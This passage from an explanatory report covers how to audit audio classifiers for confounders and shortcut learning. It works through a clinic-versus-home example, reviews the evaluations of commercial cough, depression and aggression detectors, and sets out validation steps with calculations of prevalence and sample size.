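A classifier can also pass one audit that leaves a large confounder in place. *Metadata-Conditioned Audio Transformers for Adaptive Respiratory Sound Classification* (2026) describes a widely used set of lung sounds from 126 patients, recorded on four kinds of device. One device supplied 63% of the breathing cycles but more than 80% of those labelled as crackles, which are short popping sounds in the lungs. Splitting the data by patient puts new people in the test set, but their recordings still come from the same devices. Of the 126 patients, 122 were recorded on only one device, so the data allow almost no comparison of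 devices on the same person.

### Patients in the clinic, controls at home

In the clinic example, 80% of patients and 20% of controls are recorded in the clinic, and everyone else is recorded at home. A true sign of the disease is present in 65% of patients and 35% of controls. Suppose the study produces three models. The first uses only the room, the second uses the room and the disease sign, and the third uses only the disease sign.

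The next table shows the results the audits would give, calculated from those percentages. The calculation assumes equal numbers of patients and controls, rooms with different background noise, and models whose scores are correct probabilities for the study's own participants. The figures are ROC-AUCs unless labeled otherwise.

| Audit | Room only | Room and disease sign | Disease sign only |
|---|---|---|---|
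| Random or group-wise split | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Test set matched by age and sex, but not room | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Test set matched by room, with half of each group in the clinic | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| New classifier trained on the background between coughs | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Room label alone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Slope of controls' average score against each room's disease rate | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0 |
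| Share of people whose result changes between clinic and home | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| New hospital that records everyone in the clinic | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| New hospital with the original study's arrangement | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

Of the three models, the best one for use elsewhere scores lowest on an ordinary test. The background-only classifier and the room label give the same result for all three because they test the data rather than the models. That result is a useful warning before training, but it can't identify the model that ignores the room. Predicting the room from a model's features might not identify it either, since the prediction might succeed for all three.

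Matching by room, checking the slope, and recording people in both places each distinguish the model that uses only the disease sign from the other two. The first two require a record of where each recording took place. With only two rooms, a straight line always fits the average scores perfectly, so only its slope is informative.

The 0.58 on the room-matched test set understates what the two-cue model has learned about the disease. The room no longer separates patients from controls, but it still shifts the model's scores, which makes the ranking less accurate. Comparing patients only with controls recorded in the same room gives 0.65.

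External validation catches reliance on the room cue only if room and disease are not linked in the same way at the new hospital. Even then, ROC-AUC does not distinguish the two-cue model from the one that uses only the disease sign, because both score 0.65. The models differ at the old threshold, where the two-cue model labels everyone ill.

### What a confounder can score by itself

A confounder-only baseline is the ROC-AUC from ranking test participants by a confounder alone, such as age or the disease rate at their site. It shows how well a model could do using only that information. In *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening*, Kafentzis and Arvaniti recommend reporting this baseline for the exact people in the test set. Researchers usually check age balance by comparing averages, but ROC-AUC depends on how everyone's ages are ordered, so the two can disagree.

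They advise against training a model on age and using its score as the baseline, because cross-validation can push that score too low and make the voice model look better than it is. In an extreme case, a model scores everyone by the share of patients in its training data. With ten patients and ten controls, holding out one patient leaves 9 patients among the other 19 people, so the held-out patient scores 0.474. A held-out control scores 10/19, or 0.526. Every control therefore ranks above every patient, and the ROC-AUC is 0 instead of 0.5. In the COPD data, a linear model trained on age did significantly worse than age itself on the matched pairs.

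It is also worth ranking people by how close they are to the typical patient's age, which predicted COPD better than age itself did.

Researchers often calculate a confidence interval by redrawing the participants at random many times, which can also undo their matching. When Kafentzis and Arvaniti redrew patients and controls separately, the matched pairs were broken up and 73% of the redrawn groups exceeded the usual limit for age imbalance, compared with 2.4% when they redrew whole pairs.

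*Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (2018) describes a *restricted permutation* test, which goes further than a baseline by checking whether a model has learned the confounder. Researchers shuffle the diagnoses only among people who share the same value of the confounder, then train and test the model again. In the clinic example, 80% of the people recorded in the clinic would still have the label "ill", but the label would no longer depend on who was actually ill. With a group-wise split, any score reliably above 0.5 would have to come from the room, and the score here would be about 0.80.

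Subtracting this 0.80 from the two-cue model's 0.85 leaves only 0.05, which understates how well the disease sign predicts on its own. Alone, it would score 0.65, which is 0.15 above guessing. *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues, 2019) showed that restricted permutations measure a confounder's influence correctly only when confounders account for the whole association between the labels and the features. If the recordings also contain a true sign of disease, the estimate can be biased.

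Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, measure how well each factor predicts the label (its utility) and how easily a model can detect it in the data (its detectability), before anyone trains a diagnostic model. They applied the method to a collection of 25,331 skin images labelled as malignant or benign:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
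| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year was the most likely shortcut of the three, perhaps because it reflects the camera or clinic. Age was harder to detect, and skin colour did not predict the diagnosis in this collection. Drenkow and colleagues estimated that a model relying on a cue as useful as the year could lose about 0.2 in ROC-AUC if the link between cue and diagnosis disappeared. They tested the method on images, medical notes and tabular hospital data rather than sound, but an audio researcher could make the same two measurements for phones or clinics.

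### A model may ignore a device it could recognise

Researchers test whether a model's features contain information about the recording device by keeping the model fixed and training a small classifier to identify the device from those features. They then test the classifier on recordings of people who weren't in its training data. High accuracy shows that the features contain this information, but not that the model uses it for its diagnosis.

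Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the difference with chest X-rays in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs, using one dataset in which patients with the condition were about 11 years older than those without it, and another in which the ages were balanced. They compared networks whose features predicted age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age for networks trained on the balanced data, compared with 47% for those trained on the skewed data.

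Changing how much age information a network's features contain gives better evidence that the network uses it. Brown and colleagues gave each network a second task, predicting age, and adjusted the training to make its features more or less informative about age. They trained 125 versions on each dataset. Versions whose features contained more age information tended to have larger performance gaps between ages when trained on the skewed data, but there was no significant relationship with the balanced data.

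The test can also suggest that a suspected factor is not the cause. A skin-disease model contained a lot of information about age and was less sensitive to acne in older people, but changing the amount of age information did not consistently change that gap, so something else was probably responsible. The test's drawbacks are that it requires training many models and that researchers must already know which factor to test.

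Another approach is to change the recording. *Speaker-Disentangled Remote Speech Detection of Asthma and COPD Exacerbations* (2026) used software to convert all the speech to one person's voice. The task was to tell flare-ups of asthma or COPD from stable periods. When the same speakers appeared in training and testing, the conversion lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.89 to 0.81. When no speaker appeared in both, it lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.62 to 0.44, which is no better than guessing.

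The paper concludes that the model had been using characteristics of the speakers. But under a speaker-wise split, the model cannot have remembered the people in the test set. The fall from 0.62 could mean that it relied on traits shared by many speakers, such as age or sex. It could also mean that the conversion removed breathiness and other effects of the disease, and an intervention that does so cannot identify a shortcut.

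### A drop in performance does not identify its cause

A model with no shortcut could also fall from 0.85 to 0.65 in the new hospital, as the two-cue model did. If a true sign of disease were audible in 85% of patients and 15% of controls, a model that used only that sign would score 0.85. If a poor microphone changed those figures to 65% and 35%, the score would fall to 0.65. Milder disease among the new patients could also lower the score. In the Peruvian tuberculosis test, the people, the phones and the distance from the microphone all changed at once.

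Researchers can separate such causes by changing one property of the test recordings at a time. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) did this with detectors of synthetic speech in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*. They compared two networks, one trained with artificial noise, as is common, and one trained with both artificial noise and random trimming of the silence. Then they added four seconds of silence to the start of every test recording and measured an error score that combines missed fakes and false alarms.

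The first network's cost rose from 0.004 to about 0.26, while the second's fell slightly, from 0.203 to about 0.18. Compression with GSM, a mobile-phone standard, raised the two networks' costs by similar proportions, 81% and 68%. Rubio and colleagues conclude that the first network had learned to use silence as a shortcut, and that the compression was an ordinary domain shift, which makes the task harder for any model.

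The silence experiment is good evidence of a shortcut, but the networks take in only about four seconds of sound. If the researchers added the silence before cutting the recordings to that length, they may have pushed out much of the speech. The reasoning about compression is less secure, because two networks can also degrade equally if both have learned the same shortcut. The second network also started with a much higher cost, which suggests that a developer who removes a shortcut may have to accept a worse benchmark score.

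If a medical classifier uses the clinic's sound as a shortcut for illness, moving people into the clinic should raise everyone's score, including healthy people's. If the clinic's noise only hides the sign of disease, the move should bring the scores of patients and controls closer together.

### Can explanations reveal an unknown cue?

The audits so far mostly require someone to suspect a particular factor. Explanation methods might help when nobody does, because they estimate which parts of a recording influenced the model's answer. One method silences short stretches of a recording and measures how the answer changes. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues, 2025) compared such explanations with human annotations of when each sound occurred, and some matched almost perfectly.

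A person may not recognise a problem even when an explanation points to the right moment in a recording. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a classifier for use. None of the explanation methods helped people who had not been told what to look for. Among those who had been told, only one method helped, and only when the cue was visible. Some methods also made a classifier appear to rely on a false cue when it did not.

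Rankings of important features can be unstable too. In the COPD study, rankings from different splits of the data were almost uncorrelated, with an average correlation of 0.03 for a model with 50 inputs. A researcher who looked at only one split could have given a convincing explanation for whichever feature ranked first.

### The planted-cue experiment

In September 2026, Bolaños and colleagues tested whether combining explanations from many recordings would work better. They used the classifiers described earlier. For each of five sounds, one classifier was trained with an accompanying sound and a comparison classifier was trained without it. Every dataset had five kinds of sound, with 500 clips of each.

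The researchers divided each clip into 100-millisecond segments and repeatedly masked different combinations of them. A second model estimated how much each segment affected the classifier's answer. The researchers kept the most influential tenth of the clip, silenced the rest, and used six audio-language models (programs that describe sound in words) to describe what remained. For each of the six, a text model condensed the descriptions of 30 clips into five recurring concepts. The researchers accepted a concept if it appeared for at least three of the six audio-language models.

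They counted a shortcut as learned if a classifier did significantly better on clips with the accompanying sound than on clips without it. By that standard, the classifiers learned four of the five shortcuts.

| Target and planted cue | Shortcut learned? | Accepted concepts, with the number of models that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | Yes | Laughter (5), applause (4) |
| Car and male speech | Yes | Male speech (5), car engine (4) |
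| Liquid and female speech | Yes | Speaking (4), water splashing (3) |
| Bird and wind | Yes | Bird chirping (4), continuous sound (3) |
| Dog and clock | No | Dog barking (6), sneezing (4), grunting (4), whimpering (4) |

The method clearly identified three of the four learned shortcuts. It described the fourth only as "continuous sound", so someone would have to listen to the clips to discover that this was wind. One of the audio-language models named the wind, but an auditor would not know in advance which model to trust. The method reported no planted cue for the five comparison classifiers or the dog classifier, so the researchers counted no false alarms.

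That count covers only the planted cues. For the comparison applause classifier, the accepted concepts were "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion" as well as "applause". The researchers attribute "explosion" to a misheard burst of clapping, but crowd sounds were common in the applause clips. They present this as a strength, since the method may reveal shortcuts nobody planted. But they did not test whether the classifier depended on crowd noise, so crowd noise could be a real shortcut or a false alarm.

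The experiment's cues, laughter and speech, also suit the method because they start and stop and have names. A microphone's frequency response affects every segment of a recording, so keeping the most influential tenth would not isolate it, and a program that describes sounds may be unable to describe it. In the clinic example, the method might report a hum if the clinic had a loud fan, but it would probably miss a difference in echo. Adebayo and colleagues had a similar problem with blur, which was harder to detect than a tag even when they knew it was there.

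### An order for the audits

A team that already has its recordings can run the audits roughly from cheapest to most demanding:

1. Split the data by person, machine or part. This needs only an identifier, and leakage would distort the results of most later audits.
2. Calculate confounder-only baselines for age, sex, site, device and recording date. A spreadsheet is enough, and the team can do it before training a model.
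3. Run the non-speech test, or train on the background between coughs. This takes a short training run and can reveal differences that nobody recorded in the spreadsheet.
4. Predict the device and site from the features, then regress the model's scores on site prevalence. The prediction shows which factors deserve attention, and the regression tests the model itself. Both need site labels, and the regression needs more than two or three sites to be convincing.
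5. Build a matched test set using the factors that earlier audits identified. Matching discards participants, so it pays to know which factors matter first.
6. Use explanation methods to look for cues missing from the list. They take more computing and human listening, and they produce suspicions for the next audit to test.
7. Change one suspected factor at a time. Editing existing files is cheaper, but recording the same people on another device or in another room is more realistic.
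8. Test the finished model on independently collected data. This requires new people and often new sites, and a failure is much easier to interpret after the earlier audits.

The order changes if recruitment has not started. Placing a second phone beside the first, or recording some people in both rooms, takes little extra effort while participants are present. Afterwards, the team would have to invite them back, and by then the disease may have changed.

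## How were audio classifiers that reached the market checked?

A school or clinic that buys an audio classifier usually can't run these audits, because the seller keeps the training recordings. The buyer has to rely on evaluations that the company or outsiders have made public. Such evaluations exist for a phone cough test for COVID-19, a voice screen for depression, microphones meant to detect aggression, and several cough counters.

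### ResApp's cough test for COVID-19

ResApp Health, an Australian company, was already developing software to diagnose lung diseases from coughs when the pandemic began. In March 2022 it announced the results of a COVID-19 pilot with 741 people in the United States and India, 446 of them infected. BioSpectrum Asia's *ResApp announces positive results for new novel smartphone-based COVID-19 screening test* (2022) reports a sensitivity of 92%, which the company said was higher than rapid antigen tests achieve in real use. CLP's *Smartphone COVID Test Effectively Detects Infections* reports a specificity of 80% and describes the intended use, in which people would cough into a phone first and only those who tested positive would need an antigen or PCR test.

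Sensitivity alone is a poor way to compare two tests, because a test that flags everyone has a sensitivity of 100%. If 20 of every 1,000 people were infected, a test with ResApp's figures would catch about 18 of them and also flag 196 people without the virus.

The trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Pilot Study for the Collection Of Vocalized, Individual Digital Cough Sound*, describes collecting coughs, self-reported symptoms and PCR tests to develop the screening tool. The entry rules listed by the Reagan-Udall Foundation required participants to live in the US and own an iPhone, but staff at partner sites used a study phone. If most infected people had come through one of these routes, or from one of the two countries, the phone or the country could have predicted infection. There is no evidence that this happened. But the results had not been published in a journal or peer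 reviewed when SlashGear's *This Health Company Created An App That Detects COVID-19* covered them, so outsiders could not check how the groups were balanced, or whether ResApp had tested its software on people whose coughs were also used to train it.

ResApp had asked its participants about symptoms, so it could have calculated how well their answers alone predicted infection. That comparison would have been especially useful because, in the British study, asking enrolled people whether they had any symptoms had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 73%, about as good overall as the 92% and 80% of ResApp's software. The two studies recruited different people, so these figures don't show that the software detected only symptoms.

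Soon after the announcement, the drug company Pfizer offered to buy ResApp, initially for around $65 million, according to New Atlas.

### Kintsugi's screen for depression

Kintsugi, a Californian startup, built software to detect signs of depression from how people speak. Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, tested it on adults in the US and Canada recruited through social media. Three of the five authors worked for the company. Participants spent at least 25 seconds answering "How was your day?" on their own devices. They also filled in the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that scores nine symptoms of depression from 0 to 27. The researchers counted a score of 10 or more as moderate to severe depression.

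The software was trained on 10,442 people and tested on 4,456 others. It did not classify 920 of the second group, about 20%, and recommended further evaluation instead. The published figures exclude these 920 people.

| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a verdict | 71.3% | 73.5% |
| Women | 74.0% | 68.9% |
| Men | 59.3% | 83.9% |
| Under 60 | 71.9% | 71.8% |
| 60 and over | 63.4% | 86.8% |

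People with and without depression responded to the same advertisements and answered the same question, which avoids the clinic-and-home problem, but their devices and surroundings could still have differed. The researchers converted every recording to 16,000 measurements a second to reduce differences between microphones, but Salvi and colleagues could identify phone models from speech at that rate. The researchers also did not test the software on an independently recruited group. Their description suggests that they used the same 4,456 people to tune and test the software, which could have slightly inflated the results.

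Mazur and colleagues did not report how well age or sex alone predicted depression, but their confidence intervals allow a rough estimate for sex. Women made up about three-quarters of the people with high PHQ-9 scores and two-thirds of the others, so predicting depression from sex alone would give a ROC-AUC of about 0.55. The software's yes/no results would give about 0.72, so it did more than recognise women's voices. It still missed 41% of the men with high scores, compared with 26% of the women. The researchers suggest that it may have been trained on too few men, and note that such software can wrongly associate a masculine voice with a lower chance of depression.

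In ordinary screening, most positive results from Mazur and colleagues' software would be wrong. In their study, 69% of the people it flagged had high PHQ-9 scores, but so did just over 45% of all participants. They put the share of Americans with major depressive episodes at 8.6%. At that rate, with the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 20% of positive results would be correct.

### Did Kintsugi's software listen to the words?

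Kintsugi's former machine-learning team later released a newer model and explained how they built it in *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (Abramenko, Stein and Vaz, 2026). They used about 65,000 recordings from roughly 34,000 people across the US, and kept all of each speaker's recordings in the same data split. Participants talked about topics such as a favourite sport or holiday. The model reached about 71% sensitivity and specificity for depression, averaged over two PHQ-9 thresholds. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one because the newer model classified every participant.

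The team's experiments contradict the model's page, *dam*, which describes the model as working only from the acoustic properties of speech and not from its meaning. A model that read only transcripts did about as well as the team's first audio model (68.3% against 67.5%). The team then trained part of the final model to reproduce, from the sound alone, a text model's internal representation of each transcript. The final model has therefore learned to extract information about the words, although it never produces a transcript.

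To measure how much the words mattered, Abramenko and colleagues cloned the voices in 590 test recordings and had each synthetic voice read the same passage from *Frankenstein*, then one from *1984*.

| Speech | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0.79 |
| Cloned voices reading *Frankenstein* | 0.69 |
| Cloned voices reading *1984* | 0.67 |

The voices therefore carried some information about depression scores even when everyone read the same words. But that information may not come from depression, since a cloned voice preserves clues to the speaker's age and sex and may copy some of the sound of the original microphone. The drop from 0.79 is also hard to interpret, because the researchers had not trained the model on synthetic speech or people reading novels.

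Words can be a valid cue, since depression can change what people talk about. But a model that relies on them may fail when the topic changes. Choice of topic can also reflect age or sex, for example if more young men talk about sport.

The model's depression and anxiety scores had a correlation of 0.999, while the questionnaire scores they were meant to predict had a correlation of 0.846. In practice, the model produces a single score for both conditions. That score might measure general distress or some other trait linked to both questionnaires, but the researchers say they don't know why the model's two scores are so close.

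Outsiders can investigate some of these questions with *dam-dataset*, which contains the model's scores for 15,147 recordings, along with each speaker's PHQ-9 answers, age, gender, income and state, and automatic estimates of noise and loudness. They could calculate a baseline from age and gender, or compare scores among people who match on both. The dataset doesn't include the audio, so they can't run the non-speech test.

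### Kintsugi and the regulator

Kintsugi sought clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through the De Novo pathway, which is for new kinds of device with no existing equivalent. The company's slides for an FDA advisory committee, *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, list four one-hour meetings with the agency between 2022 and 2025, on topics such as the reference standard, the minimum accuracy and the design of the main trial.

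That trial was a more demanding test than the published evaluation because it compared the software with the SCID-5, a structured interview that clinicians use for diagnosis. BiotechHunter's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study* lists a planned enrolment of 1,000 people and a completion date in late 2025. Full results do not appear to be public. The slides present a 35% rate of inconclusive results as much better than current practice, in which under 4% of primary care visits include screening. They also describe the software as "language-agnostic", but the page for the released model limits it to English and warns that it may do worse in noise.

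In an earlier pilot, described in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Study*, the software received audio from the diagnostic interview itself, which could have inflated the score. People in these interviews talk about their mood, sleep and appetite, so a model that picks up words would have an easier task than on an ordinary call. The slides do not specify which recordings the main trial used.

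The FDA never ruled on the accuracy of Kintsugi's software. Hart (2026) reports in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* that Kintsugi ran out of money while waiting to make its final submission, closed, and released most of its technology. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, says in *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) that the company spent $16 million on regulatory work and never filed for De Novo clearance. The closure is therefore not evidence that the software failed or relied on a confounder.

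In *HiMA-MDD*, Chen and Peng (2026) combined scores from Kintsugi's released model with other acoustic measurements and a language model that reads interview transcripts. Removing all the acoustic information lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 78.6%, a difference of one person in the 56-person test set. They did not report how well Kintsugi's model did by itself.

### Microphones that listen for aggression

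The Dutch company Sound Intelligence makes software that runs on ceiling microphones and alerts staff when it detects an aggressive voice. According to a 2019 ProPublica story reproduced in the AI Incident Database, hundreds of schools, hospitals, shops, banks and prisons used it, including more than 100 in the US.

*Methodology*, by Kao and Gillum, describes ProPublica's own test of the detector. The reporters bought one of the microphones, licensed the software and recorded 40 students aged 15 to 18 at two high schools. They put matching microphones in the ceilings, used the settings that Sound Intelligence recommended to them, and played the recordings into the detector.

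The students first played games such as Pictionary. In about two hours, the detector triggered 565 times, although the reporters saw no aggression. Shouts and screams caused 402 of these false alarms, loud discussion 75, laughter 43 and cheering 42. Staff would have received fewer notifications, because the device combines alarms that come close together. Kao and Gillum caution that the games do not represent a normal school day.

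The students then worked in pairs to act out anger and fear, and to sing. Two listeners judged whether each scream or shout would make a reasonable school administrator investigate, and a third settled disagreements.

| Sound | Clips | Triggered the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive scream or shout | 65 | 30 (46%) |
| Other scream or shout | 50 | 17 (34%) |
| Laughter | 54 | 16 (30%) |
| Coughing | 11 | 4 (36%) |
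| Singing | 16 | 3 (19%) |

The detector flagged 46% of the aggressive screams and 34% of the playful ones. With so few clips, that difference could be chance, so the test does not show that the detector could tell the two apart. The screams were also acted, and real aggression may sound different, so these figures don't measure how well the detector recognises real aggression.

### False alarm or confounded cue?

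Most of these errors look like ordinary false alarms. Kao and Gillum found that high-pitched, rough voices tended to trigger the detector. Roughness is a legitimate cue because anger can strain the voice and make it rough, but laughing and coughing can do the same. The room and the microphone probably don't explain the errors, because the students made both kinds of scream in the same rooms with the same equipment.

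Two of the findings could involve a shortcut. In the first, ordinary speech triggered the detector 27 times in the pair tests, always in a girl's voice, and two girls' voices triggered it regularly. If the aggressive voices in the training data were higher-pitched than the others, the software could have learned to detect high pitch instead of aggression. But people also raise their pitch when they shout, so pitch could be a legitimate cue that works badly for women. Comparing the pitch of the aggressive and ordinary training recordings would help settle this, but those recordings are not public.

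Second, the detector often missed very high shrieks. Sound Intelligence told the reporters that its training data included babies' cries, labelled non-aggressive, and that shrieks may resemble them. If so, the software may have learned to classify very high-pitched sounds as non-aggressive. The company also offered a simpler explanation, that the device does not process higher frequencies.

ProPublica tested the detector at new sites, independently of its maker, but did not compare it with teachers' judgment. Sound Intelligence accepts that the detector is imperfect but maintains that it provides valuable early warning when properly calibrated. *Listening for Trouble* (2019), a blog post about ProPublica's reporting, describes a New Jersey hospital that stopped using the detector after it failed to detect a seriously agitated patient during a trial.

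### Cough counters

A cough counter only has to detect coughs, not identify their cause. This makes it much easier to check, because a person can listen to the recording and count the coughs. The coughs and the other sounds also come from the same room and device, so the counter can't use differences in room or device to tell them apart.

A cough counter can still fail on coughs unlike those it was tested on. In *Validation of an ambulatory cough detection and counting application using voluntary cough*, Vizel, Yigla and colleagues (2010) tested PulmoTrack-CC, a counter with body-worn sensors, on healthy volunteers who coughed on purpose while lying down, sitting, walking and climbing stairs. The team included staff from the device's maker, KarmelSonix. A comparison of cough monitors in *Nighttime Continuous Contactless Smartphone-Based Cough Monitoring for the Ward* reports that the device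 detected only 26% of coughs in a later independent test of ten people. Over four hours, its count was typically about 100 coughs too low.

Hyfe, whose app recorded the coughs in the CODA tuberculosis collection, also has a phone-based cough counter. *Performance evaluation of the smartphone-based AI cough monitoring app* tested it on sounds that people made on request in a controlled setting. The researchers called the results encouraging but said the app still needed testing in the clinics where people would use it.

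A research system for people with asthma provides stronger evidence that phones can count coughs, though its developers tested it themselves. *Automatic Recognition, Segmentation, and Sex Assignment of Nocturnal Asthmatic Coughs* compares the system's counts with those of human listeners for 15 people over 421 nights. On average, the system wrongly counted 1.76 sounds a night as coughs and missed 1.66 real coughs. Its nightly total matched the listeners' exactly on 241 nights and was off by more than 20 coughs on only five.

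## What should an audio classifier have to show before and during use?

Listeners can check a cough counter's results, but they can't tell by ear whether a cough comes from someone with COVID-19. So the developer of a COVID-19 cough test has to show that its score depends on the disease and that acting on the score has some benefit.

The steps below run roughly from cheap to expensive. Each has a result that should make the developer stop or start again.

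| Step | What the developer does | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intended use | States who records whom, on which device, where, and what happens after an alarm | The result would not change any decision |
| 2. Recording | Records people with and without the disease in the same way | The two groups can only come from different places |
| 3. Log | Notes the device, site, gain and recruitment route for every recording | A device or site has only cases or only controls |
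| 4. Analysis plan | Fixes the threshold, exclusions and main comparison in advance | The study is too small to answer its own question |
| 5. Internal test | Splits the data by person or part, and holds out whole sites | The score is near chance on held-out sites |
| 6. External test | Runs the unchanged model at new sites | It misses its accuracy target at the fixed threshold |
| 7. Baseline | Compares the model with a questionnaire or another cheap method | The audio adds too little to matter |
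| 8. Prospective trial | Tries the classifier on new patients in ordinary care | Patients do no better than with usual care |

### Stating the use and recording both groups alike

A useful statement of intended use might read: "Nurses in district clinics will record adults who have coughed for two weeks, on one named phone held 50 cm away, and send everyone with a positive result for a sputum test." The test participants must then include people with asthma and bronchitis, because they attend the same clinics. Coppock and colleagues found that all their COVID-19 classifiers became less useful as the share of uninfected people with symptoms rose from 10% to 30%, so accuracy measured in summer may not hold in winter.

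The statement should also specify which error is worse. Vieira and colleagues note that a missed fault costs a factory much more than a false alarm, while plain accuracy weights both errors equally.

The simplest way to record cases and controls under the same conditions is to enrol everyone who meets the entry rule, such as every coughing adult at a clinic, and record them before anyone knows their test result. The two groups then share the same rooms, phones, staff and days, though they may still differ in age or symptoms. Coppock and colleagues advise planning recruitment so that cases and controls can be matched later.

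They recommend storing with each recording the person's age, gender, symptoms and location, the time since the test, and the study's recruitment criteria. Their own log included the centre that handled each swab, which let them remove people whose swabs were tested by a laboratory under investigation for unreliable results. Privacy law limits how much personal information a study may collect, but most details of the recording equipment are less sensitive.

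The equipment log should include the phone model, operating-system version, app version, file format, sampling rate and microphone distance. That may not be enough because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, phone makers do not document how their microphones process sound. Many phones use automatic gain control, which turns quiet sounds up and loud ones down. Staff can check for changes in this processing by playing the same reference tone from a fixed speaker every morning.

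### Fixing the analysis and testing on new sites

The analysis plan should set the comparisons and data splits, as the British COVID-19 study's plan did, and include a rule for counting recordings that the classifier rejects. If a classifier has a sensitivity of 80% on the recordings it accepts but gives no answer for a fifth of patients, it detects only 64% of the people with the disease, assuming it rejects the ill and the healthy equally often.

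Developers need recordings from three separate groups of people: one for training models, one for choosing between them, and one for the final test. Suppose a team trains 20 useless models and reports the best score on 50 cases and 50 controls. If the models' errors are independent, chance alone will give the best one a ROC-AUC of about 0.61.

Splitting data by person or part does not prevent every leak. Vieira and colleagues cite a survey that found leakage in at least 294 papers across 17 scientific fields, and mention models that predicted high blood pressure from the drugs that treat it. An audio study would have a similar problem if researchers recorded patients after they had started treatment or moved to an isolation ward.

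The developer should first test the model at new sites with its original threshold. If the model still ranks patients well but the threshold no longer works, a clinic could set its own threshold from local recordings. That adjustment then becomes part of the product, and the developer has to test it on further patients.

An audio classifier and the simpler method it is compared with should be tested on the same people. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining cough sounds with clinical information, which would supply a stable estimate of risk. A combined model can score well by using the clinical information alone, so the developer should report its accuracy with and without the sound.

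### How many alarms would be true?

The share of alarms that are true depends on prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease:

share true = π × sensitivity / [π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)]

where π is the prevalence. With 80% sensitivity, 80% specificity and 10,000 people, the results are:

| Prevalence | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
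|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40 | 1,990 | 2.0% |
| 2% | 160 | 1,960 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 800 | 1,800 | 30.8% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 80.0% |

Many studies recruit about as many cases as controls, as in the last row. In a population with 2% prevalence, about 12 of every 13 alarms from the same classifier would be false. For half the alarms to be true, it would need a specificity of about 98.4%.

A classifier can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. At 2% prevalence, giving everyone a laboratory test takes 50 tests for each case found. Testing only the people the classifier flags takes about 13, but misses a fifth of the cases. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a fault is 50 times as bad as a needless inspection, an alarm is worth acting on whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%.

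Machine monitors also test the same machine repeatedly, so even a low false-positive rate can produce frequent false alarms. A detector that decides once a minute makes 1,440 decisions a day. At 99% specificity, it would raise about 14 false alarms a day on each healthy machine.

### How many cases does a study need?

To estimate a sensitivity to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, a study needs roughly

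n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

people with the disease, where *p* is the expected sensitivity. For a sensitivity near 85% and a margin of five percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.0025, or 196 people. With 50 people, the margin is about ten points.

The 196 cases have to be different people, since ten coughs from one patient do not count as ten patients. At 2% prevalence, a study that enrols people regardless of disease status has to recruit about 9,800 to find 196 cases. To estimate sensitivity equally precisely on each of three phones, it needs 196 cases per phone, unless it records each patient's coughs on all three at once.

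Patients at the same site share rooms and staff, so the classifier's results for them may be alike. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases per site and ρ is the correlation between results within a site. With 20 cases per site and a correlation of 0.05, the study needs about 382 cases from 19 sites.

Few machine studies have nearly that many faulty parts. The commuter train's motors, for example, were fitted with two damaged bearings. If a detector catches both, its miss rate could still be as high as 78% (the one-sided 95% upper limit). If it catches 20 out of 20, that limit falls to 14%.

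### From an accurate score to a useful one

A prospective trial can start with a silent stage, in which the classifier runs in the clinic but staff do not see its results. This shows how often recordings fail and how the classifier performs on ordinary patients, without affecting their care. Everyone with a positive result, and at least a random sample of those with negative results, also has to take the laboratory test, because the trial cannot measure sensitivity if only people with positive results take it.

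In the second stage, some clinics, chosen at random, use the classifier's results while the others carry on as before. Researchers then compare how many cases each group finds, how soon patients start treatment, and how many people take unnecessary tests. The trial can also reveal harms that an accuracy study would miss, such as patients delaying seeking help after a false negative result. Coppock and colleagues recommend testing classifiers in real-world pilots or in randomly sampled groups, and suggest that researchers agree on standard recording procedures so that others can repeat a study.

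### What can change after release

The sound reaching a classifier can change even when its code does not. Developers can look for many of these changes without knowing anyone's diagnosis.

| Change | Possible effect | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| New phone model | Different gain and frequency response | Compare scores and alarm rates by model |
| Noise suppression in an operating-system update | Software removes breaths or the quiet end of a cough | Replay a fixed set of recordings after each update |
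| New codec (the method of compressing sound) | High frequencies disappear, or compression leaves traces | Check the bandwidth and format of incoming files |
| Ageing or blocked microphone | Quieter or muffled sound | Compare a reference tone with its original level |
| Different patients or prevalence | More or fewer true alarms, and different other illnesses | Track age, symptoms and referral route |
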